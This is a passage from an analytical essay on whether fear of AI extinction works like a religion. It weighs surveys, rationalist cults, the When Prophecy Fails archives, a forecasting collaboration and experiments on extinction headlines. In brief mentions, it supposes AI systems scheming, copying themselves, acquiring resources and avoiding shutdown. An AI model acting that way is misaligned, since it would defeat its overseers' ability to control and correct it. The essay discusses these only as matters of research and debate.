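The numbers are minimum counts, because not every topic came up in every interview. The interviewer looked for people with varied opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available, which probably made the sample more sceptical than the field. All 17 interviewees took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

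### What do different groups expect?

"The AI community" includes people with very different expectations about when human-level AI will arrive. *Big Picture AI Safety* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in general by AI Impacts, a research project, which found a median date of 2047 based on 1,714 answers. Users of two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, gave medians of 2031 and 2032. The questions weren't identical, but the gap of about 15 years suggests that AI researchers in general were much less likely than hobbyist forecasters to expect human-level AI soon. The hobbyists overlap with alignment researchers, but we can't treat the two groups as the same.

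Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the expectations of AI among Anthropic's staff and the American public. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. Of these employees, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Over half of the employees, but only 5 percent of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

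Despite these differences, the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups have had different experiences of AI, and doubt that they hold different theories of how it affects jobs.

Someone can also expect a Nobel-level discovery without fearing a catastrophe, for example if they think AI will soon cure cancer. The survey supports the claim that laboratory staff have unusually high expectations of AI, but it provides little evidence about whether those expectations are apocalyptic.

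Laboratory staff also differ among themselves. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic includes both effective altruists and people looking forward to its stock market listing, and that it has split from parts of the safety movement that helped create it. A laboratory employee may therefore know a great deal about AI without sharing alignment researchers' beliefs.

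The public's main fears are more ordinary. In late 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans online for a study published by Anthropic (2026). According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*, the two most common fears were job loss, at 64 percent, and becoming dependent on AI for thinking, at 56 percent. The most common hope was curing diseases.

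### Four explanations of agreement

Self-selection could produce most of the gap at Anthropic even if nobody changed their mind after joining. Suppose the company drew its staff from the general public. The odds that an employee expects a Nobel-level discovery are 91 to 9, or about 10.1, compared with 39 to 61, or about 0.64, for a member of the public. Self-selection alone would explain the gap if people with that expectation were about 16 times as likely to end up working there (10.1 / 0.64 ≈ 15.8). That factor is large, but perhaps not for a company founded on the idea that AI will change everything. Staff who care most about the subject may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

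Inside knowledge is a less suspicious explanation. Staff who see AI speed up their colleagues' work have a reason to expect fast progress that most people lack. In Sacher and colleagues' survey, 59 percent of staff said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. They also tracked individual employees and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools, so hiring more productive people can't fully explain the increase.

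But the researchers in both studies work for Anthropic, whose staff gain if investors expect fast progress. Working at a software company may also mislead people about other kinds of work. Programs are easy to test, and a programmer who sees AI take over most of her job could overestimate how soon the same will happen to a nurse.

Deference is a third explanation. Ole Jorgensen, an interviewee in *Big Picture AI Safety*, suspected that many people in the field defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring". Deferring can be sensible, as when a patient trusts a cardiologist. But if a thousand people repeat the judgment of three, they may mistake their agreement for a thousand separate judgments.

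Funding could affect beliefs directly, if people adopt whatever view pays, or indirectly, if only believers get the money to stay in the field. The second seems more likely, since a sceptic is unlikely to win a grant to prevent something she considers impossible. But funding can't explain how the belief began. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener warned of the "dominance of the machine", decades before anyone paid for alignment research. Nor does funding alone determine what researchers study. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, interpretability attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its grants would predict.

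Nobody has yet separated these explanations, but surveys could do it. Researchers could question people before they join a laboratory or a safety organization, and then every year afterwards:

- If self-selection explains the agreement, new recruits should already believe as much as veterans do.
- If people defer, their estimates should shift soon after a prominent figure announces a new one, even without new evidence.
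- If funding matters, people should change their views after moving to an employer with different interests.
- If staff have useful inside knowledge, their forecasts should come true more often than those of equally able outsiders.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. A student may join the field because she is already worried, adopt a respected colleague's estimate of the risk, and later see an experiment that gives her a good reason to keep it.

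### High-control groups on the rationalist fringe

Some people who fear AI have joined groups that most outsiders would call cults. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 investigation for the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs in or near the rationalist community. The best known, the Zizians, have been linked to six violent deaths. At Leverage Research, an organization that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology, some researchers began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and gradually came to believe in the occult. Factions within the organization eventually fought each other with rituals.

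Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups, and others who knew the community's early years. Most of the interviewees blamed the groups' beliefs, whereas many academics think beliefs matter less than leaders' control of members through threats, isolation or lack of sleep. Brennan argues, for example, that the Zizians became violent because they accepted an obscure version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened.

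Fear of AI contributed because people who think humanity may soon die out, but who lack the skills to work on AI safety, may attach themselves to any project that seems to help. If they believe the fate of the world depends on their state of mind, spending ten hours discussing it makes sense to them. Several interviewees said that stakes this high can also seem to excuse harming people.

Isolation made this worse. Leverage provided many of its researchers with work, housing, meals and friends, so they had few outsiders to tell them something had gone wrong. But Brennan also describes groups that did well with equally grand ideas. Mike Blume arrived at a rationalist group house depressed and unemployed, and told himself each morning that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer. The groups that stayed healthy mostly had goals in the outside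 world, where members could see whether they had succeeded. Even within Leverage, a team developing a cryptocurrency was more functional than those that spent their days analysing one another.

The investigation is useful for understanding how groups go wrong, but not for estimating how often they do. Brennan chose groups because they were dysfunctional, and belongs to the same community as the interviewees, who included Brennan's former partners and friends. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people and that their troubles make better stories. Checking this would require counting similar groups among, say, actors or yoga teachers. If, to use invented figures, six groups of 20 people came from a community of 10,000, they would make up 1.2 percent of it, but we couldn't tell whether that was unusual without knowing the rate elsewhere.

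Brennan's investigation is even weaker evidence about alignment research, because most rationalists aren't alignment researchers and many alignment researchers aren't rationalists. Nothing in it suggests that the Zizians or Leverage influenced what laboratories study. If Brennan is right that contact with the outside world protects a group, researchers who run experiments on real models should also be safer than people who only discuss the end of the world.

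### A religion or a young science?

*Whose Safety?* describes AI safety as an insular community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own terms, sources and goals. Much the same was true of the phage group, the biologists who gathered around Max Delbrück in the 1940s to study viruses that infect bacteria. They trained newcomers at a summer course, agreed to work on the same few viruses, and shared results informally before publication. The group helped found molecular biology, and three of its leaders shared a Nobel Prize in 1969.

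In the 1970s, researchers in another close-knit field, who hoped to teach apes sign language, read too much into the animals' gestures. Transformer quotes scientists who fear that studies of scheming AI could repeat this mistake, because a small, overlapping group of authors already expects to find scheming. Even without a prophecy to defend, the ape researchers saw an exciting result that wasn't there, because they wanted one and their methods didn't guard against that bias.

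Jargon, founding texts, a few generous donors and friendships between colleagues are weak evidence about whether a field is religious, and weaker evidence about whether it is right. The sense of a personal mission to save the world, which Brennan's interviewees describe vividly, is closer to religion, but people who fight epidemics or climate change may feel it too.

Critics would have better evidence that the community is religious in their sense if it treated doubt as a moral failing, for example by shunning members who stopped believing or protecting its founders from criticism. The interviews suggest otherwise, since more than half of the experts criticized a style of argument that they associated with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and several named them. But most of these experts were established and risked little by speaking. A student who depends on the community for a job, a grant and most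 of her friends may find it harder to say that she no longer believes in the danger. None of these studies followed people who left the community.

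## Do those beliefs change when evidence arrives?

Critics who call belief in superintelligence a faith expect it to survive contrary evidence. The standard account of how a faith does this is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe her.

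No saucer came. According to the book, Martin then received a "Christmas message" explaining that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. Her followers, who had turned most reporters away, now contacted the press themselves.

Festinger and his colleagues used the case to introduce the theory of cognitive dissonance. Someone who has given up a job or a reputation for a belief finds it painful to admit that the belief is false. If other believers support her, she may reinterpret the failure and try to convert people, because converts reassure her that she was right. If this happens with AI, believers should be at least as confident after a predicted date for superintelligence passes as they were before, and should try harder to convert others.

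### What the archives show

Thomas Kelly argues in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025) that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that its authors knew it. According to Bunk's *It’s One of the Most Influential Social Psychology Studies Ever*, Kelly is an independent scholar who used Festinger's papers, which became available only in early 2025.

The theory requires recruiting to rise after the prophecy fails, but Kelly found that the group had recruited energetically beforehand. In early December, during what Festinger and his colleagues described as a period of little recruiting, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining their beliefs to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December, after one promised saucer had failed to appear but before the date of the flood, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for about an hour and a half. Festinger and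 his colleagues presented this lecture as an example of the group's new zeal.

The researchers also helped produce the behaviour they reported. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Charles Laughead, one of her two most important followers, followed him out. When Riecken said he was struggling with his faith, Laughead replied with a speech that included the words "I can't afford to doubt." Martin wrote the Christmas message only after Riecken had gone back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that researchers and paid observers made up about a third of the group.

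The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected saucers to pick her up physically, and 24 later volumes of her teachings don't defend the prediction or repeat the Christmas message. Kelly says that she recanted, which slightly overstates the change. Laughead suggested to the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", the kind of reinterpretation that cognitive dissonance theory predicts. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs afterwards, and that flaws in one study don't weaken the theory much. Kelly had already argued that only belief in the specific prophecy should count. Festinger and his colleagues didn't expect the followers of William Miller to give up Christianity when Christ failed to return in 1844.

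The model still holds in two respects, since people may reinterpret a failure for a while and a general outlook can outlast a particular prediction. But later researchers mostly failed to find the predicted rise in commitment. A Baha'i group, for example, lost members and enthusiasm after its prediction of apocalypse failed. Kelly also finds survivorship bias in the literature, because scholars can study a surviving sect more easily than one that has disappeared. An influential 1985 review gave five examples of groups that survived a failed prophecy. Kelly reports that two of them fell apart immediately, one lost many of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.

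Critics therefore can't assume that a religious group becomes more fervent when it is proved wrong, because many collapse instead. To find out whether people who fear AI respond to evidence, we have to look at what they do.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. The median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

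Some readers thought the two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough, so the institute organized an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls over eight weeks in April and May 2023. They proposed roughly 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a version in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

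Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The organizers chose them partly because each had given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. The concerned participants were experts whom the organizers expected to give more than 10 percent. The organizers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community, so they are the kind of people critics have in mind, though perhaps unusually willing to talk to opponents. Because the organizers selected people who disagreed, the gap between the two groups doesn't show how far apart experts and forecasters are in general.

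Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition required humanity to go extinct, or to fall below a million people or a trillion dollars of annual output and stay there for a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
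| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians were 250 times apart at the start and about 167 times apart at the end. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60 to 30 percent. Another participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species died out when humans arrived. One moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people would survive, and one gave no reason.

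A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased than the superforecasters. The commenter argued that the concerned may be among the most important people in history if they are right, and that stories of apocalypse and salvation give people a "quasi-religious sense of meaning", while superforecasters would lose little by raising an estimate from one in a thousand to 2 or 3 percent. The suspicion is reasonable, but we would expect people protecting a source of meaning to resist becoming less afraid. Six of the 11 people in the concerned group became less afraid during the project, and none became more afraid.

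The sceptics were at least as hard to persuade. Five raised their estimates for reasons other than correcting a typing error, and four lowered them. Resistance to persuasion therefore doesn't show that a belief is religious, since superforecasters resisted too.

Participants may also have been reasonable not to change their estimates. They heard arguments for eight weeks, but most of these were already public, and little happened in that time to show which were right. Probability also limits how much people can expect their estimates to change. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent.

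Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, since both groups could summarize most of their opponents' arguments. But another commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary left out an important claim, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The concerned group had put this claim first on its own list. The sceptics thought instead that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Each side treated the outcome it expected as the default and asked the other to prove that many things would happen to prevent it.

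### Four disagreements about the future

Both groups saw about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people intellectually in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how long it would then take AI to surpass people at everything that matters. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still require people, and that robots and widespread adoption would come slowly. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

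They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction. Sceptics accepted that such goals were possible but saw no reason to expect them to be common. One pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes without trying to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned participants replied with the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that an AI could wipe people out without hating them.

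The groups disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. Sceptics stressed that people live in many remote places and that some would probably survive even a terrible attack. Several concerned participants thought an AI capable of killing most people could also kill the rest. One proposed crux was whether a panel of superforecasters in 2030 would be more than 90 percent confident that a technology capable of causing extinction would exist by 2100. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would be 0.75 percent, compared with 0.19 percent otherwise. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 25 percent either way. The groups also disagreed about the chance of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, with a median of 32 percent among concerned participants and 1 percent among sceptics.

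The remaining dispute was about how well society would respond. Sceptics expected people to notice early harms and act on them, while concerned participants thought competition would make companies and governments careless. The median sceptic gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, and the median concerned participant gave 4 percent. Of the four disputes, only this one had new evidence from the spring of 2023, and three concerned participants changed their minds about it.

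The two groups' forecasts are much more alike over a longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The median forecast was 40 percent among concerned participants and 30 percent among sceptics. Concerned participants put most of the danger before 2100, while sceptics spread it over the centuries. Expecting the end soon is more typical of apocalypticism than expecting danger eventually, so the critics' comparison fits the concerned group better on this point. But the sceptics' forecasts make it hard to dismiss the danger as a fantasy peculiar to believers.

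### Waiting for their friends to change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each proposed crux by how much participants expected to learn from it, taking into account how likely each answer was. Of the questions with answers due by 2030, each group expected to learn most from whether people like themselves would change their minds.

The concerned group's main question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimate of the risk. The median concerned participant thought this 20 percent likely. If it happened, they would put the risk at 6 percent, while the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate. Sceptics cared most about whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more. If that happened, the median sceptic would raise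 their own estimate to 1 percent.

This could be conformity, which a critic would expect from a congregation. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants took a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. The forecasts can't distinguish between the two explanations, but they show that each group trusts its own authorities much more than the other's. An announcement may therefore persuade one group and have no effect on the other.

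The question whose answer would bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organization would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The concerned group's median forecast was 25 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent. One typical pair of opponents began 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would reduce their expected gap by only about 1.2 points. Most of that reduction would come from a negative result, because several years without these abilities would reassure the concerned side.

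Participants weren't always good judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates because of the response from governments and the public. Their answers also depended on how long they thought about a question. One question described a future in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. Their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe in that future was 37 percent when they had about ten minutes to think and 17 percent when they had an hour, perhaps because some of them expected early disasters to provoke a strong response.

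### What do the two sides argue about?

The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly over causes and forecasts. This supports a similar conclusion, though the study did not bring opponents together. The researchers used language models to compare arguments in pairs and look for incompatible premises. They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the others had been settled.

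They also examined AI companionship, where values and definitions mattered much more. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of an AI companion company, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measurements, but he raised a question that more data on loneliness wouldn't settle: whether relief from an artificial partner is the good that people should want.

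Koçak and colleagues found that, within a given topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of moral and factual premises. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises, 5.85 on average compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. This small difference is consistent with the sceptics' complaint in the collaboration that the case for catastrophe has too many steps.

A weakness of the method is that speakers left more than 40 percent of their value judgments unstated, so the language models had to infer them. A religious commitment that shaped someone's view of AI would probably go unstated too, and a speaker might offer causal arguments for a belief held for other reasons. The study shows what kind of evidence would bear on the arguments people give, but not whether those people would accept it.

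### Who predicted AI progress best?

Forecasts with known outcomes are a better test of who follows the evidence. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to AI benchmark results that later occurred.

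Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of more recent forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed that by July. Todd, who co-founded the effective altruism organization 80,000 Hours, was more bullish than most but also too cautious. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

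On the speed of progress, people who expected a great deal from AI were closer to the truth than those who relied on the usual pace of change. Anyone who still describes those expectations as mere faith has to explain why they turned out to be more accurate. But "AI experts" and alignment researchers are not the same group, and the concerned participants in the collaboration didn't always do better. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 was 10 percent, while the sceptics' was 20 percent. After the proofs of 2026, both figures look much too low, though the sceptics' was closer.

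Being right about progress also doesn't make someone right about extinction. A rough calculation with the collaboration's medians shows why. Suppose existential catastrophe from AI requires powerful AI to arrive first. The chance of catastrophe by 2100 is then the chance that powerful AI arrives by that date, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Dividing each group's final estimate by its chance of powerful AI gives:

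- Concerned: 20% / 0.88 ≈ 22.7%
- Sceptical: 0.12% / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

Even if powerful AI were certain, the sceptics' estimate would rise only from 0.12 to about 0.13 percent. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what such an AI would do and what people could do about it, which mathematics benchmarks don't test.

The sceptics' poor record on timing should still worry them somewhat. One of their main reasons for giving a low figure was that AI, robots and new weapons would take longer to develop than the concerned group thought. If AI arrives decades earlier than the sceptics expected, there is more time for something to go wrong before 2100 and less time to prepare. Their doubts that AI would have dangerous goals or could easily kill everyone don't depend on timing, so Todd's scores don't affect them.

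### Missed dates and changes of mind

People who fear AI have also predicted dates that proved wrong. In 2001 the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, guessed that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but the institute never built that AI.

Such a failure counts against more than the date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2001 someone thought it equally likely that the institute's reasoning was sound or unsound. If it was sound, there was an 80 percent chance of success by 2010, and if it was unsound, a 10 percent chance. When 2010 passed without success, the probability that the reasoning was sound should have fallen from 50 percent to

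0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18 percent.

Someone who merely moved the date to 2020 and stayed just as confident in the reasoning would be behaving as O'Sullivan describes. But the missed date is only weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. A person could reasonably still believe that it would be, just as a geologist who wrongly predicted an earthquake for last year can still think the fault is dangerous.

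Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute in 2000, at first wanted to build superintelligence as quickly as possible because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would act well. Within a few years he had rejected that assumption, and he has argued against it ever since. This change was more important than revising a date, and it shows that he could give up a comforting belief central to his work. However, he did so because of arguments, before there were any advanced systems to observe.

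More recent changes have followed events more closely, and in both directions. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the median date for human-level AI moved from about 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his estimate later. In late 2025 he said that progress was somewhat slower than in his scenario, and gave a date of around 2030. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from Mythos 5 after the hacking incidents of 2026.

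These examples show that some prominent people revise their views, but not how common this is. Newspapers report on famous scientists who become afraid of AI, but a researcher who gradually stops worrying may change jobs without any coverage. The 2023 collaboration recorded its participants' estimates in advance, along with what they said would change those estimates. Most of its questions will have answers by 2030, and the institute could then ask the same 22 people whether they changed their minds as they had predicted.

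## Do apocalyptic or religious words change what people worry about?

Most people hear about the idea that AI could end humanity from headlines. Political scientists and psychologists have run experiments on this kind of brief exposure, and the results bear on one of the critics' claims, that talk of extinction displaces concern about present harms.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans.

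Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to human survival, another about present harms, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in the answers would come from the subject and not from the prose. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. (Not everyone answered all three questions.)

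Readers of the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted them from present harms, they should have rated those harms lower. The table shows how their ratings of present harms differed from the control group's. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

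| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
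| How much would they matter? | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How much would they matter? | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction to the one critics predict, though only one of those six is statistically significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which is just short of statistical significance and was not reproduced in the larger third experiment. The simple average of the results from those two experiments is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so a slight distraction remains possible. In every group in the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

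The paper's title slightly overstates these figures. Hoes stated the conclusion more carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Ratings also can't show how people would divide something scarce. Suppose a donor with $10 million rates the importance of biased algorithms at 8 and of extinction at 5, and divides her money in proportion. She gives about $6.2 million to work on bias. A frightening article then raises her rating for extinction to 7 and leaves the other at 8, so work on bias now gets about $5.3 million. Her concern about bias hasn't changed, but she gives about $800,000 less to address it. That amount would stay the same if the article also led her to increase her total giving to about $11.5 million.

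Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings, which force a choice, in their first two experiments, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats their result as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas.

The headlines also differed in which danger they described. An experiment on religious framing would have to describe the same danger twice, once in plain words and once in religious or apocalyptic ones. Hoes and Gilardi's result is therefore about warnings of extinction, not the wording of those warnings.

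### An hour of argument

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a talk, which gave them more to think about than five headlines would. In March 2026 Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put objections to him for another 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people answered how likely they thought AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

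The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people didn't move, but 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. The change depended on how much they already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | −4 points |

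The survey is weak evidence about the public. Respondents chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was around 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Half of the roughly 180 people in the room don't appear in the matched results. The survey had no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. It had no questions about bias or jobs, so it can't show whether fear of extinction displaced other concerns.

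The differences by familiarity are more useful, because critics of alignment research are talking about people who have spent years on the subject. If one evening moves newcomers by 12 points and well-read people by three, we can't use experiments on newcomers to estimate how religious or apocalyptic language affects researchers. Long exposure could have a much larger effect than a headline, since researchers hear the same ideas from friends, employers and funders. It could also have a smaller effect, if people get used to dramatic language and discount it.

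Training programmes for new AI safety researchers often have more good applicants than places. Someone could follow applicants who narrowly got in and others who narrowly missed, and compare what they worried about and worked on five years later. This would be a substitute for an experiment, because nobody can assign people at random to ten years in the AI safety community.

### Why extinction warnings rarely mobilized people

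Apocalyptic language would have to sway voters before it could affect funding through politics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that it has mostly failed to sway them. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they wouldn't have wanted this conclusion.

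They offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. Finally, they engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely to. A typical participant saw each message three or four times (15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3).

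Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method measures only relative appeal. Someone who found all 18 messages moving would still have to mark some of them as the least persuasive, so a low score doesn't mean a message has no effect. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to describe a theme, and one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health.

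The psychological explanations are less secure than the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. They also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, raised public concern. They say people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, reminders of death don't necessarily put people off, and whether people can picture the danger matters more.

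Events in September 2026 are some evidence against the claim that extinction warnings don't mobilize people. Jacob Coxon's warning, posted when he left Anthropic, passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Politicians responded to Coxon within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

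Similar warnings had very different receptions, so wording alone can't explain why. Lichtenberg points to the spread of opposition to data centres during 2026. By September, polls found that at least 71 percent of Americans opposed having one built near them, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more people encounter it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against him.

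Views are a poor measure of mobilization, and we can't tell from one episode what caused it. But the data-centre explanation fits Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to start from problems people already have. It would also mean that anger about a present problem helped get people to listen to a warning about extinction. Critics who expect the two concerns to compete would have predicted the opposite.

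### Does thinking about God change how people see AI?

Critics also suspect, more literally, that people carry religious habits of mind over to machines. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, predicts that people will treat a superintelligence as infallible and stop questioning its decisions. His example is the pocket calculator, whose answers nobody checks. But people trust calculators because they are almost always right, which needs no religious explanation.

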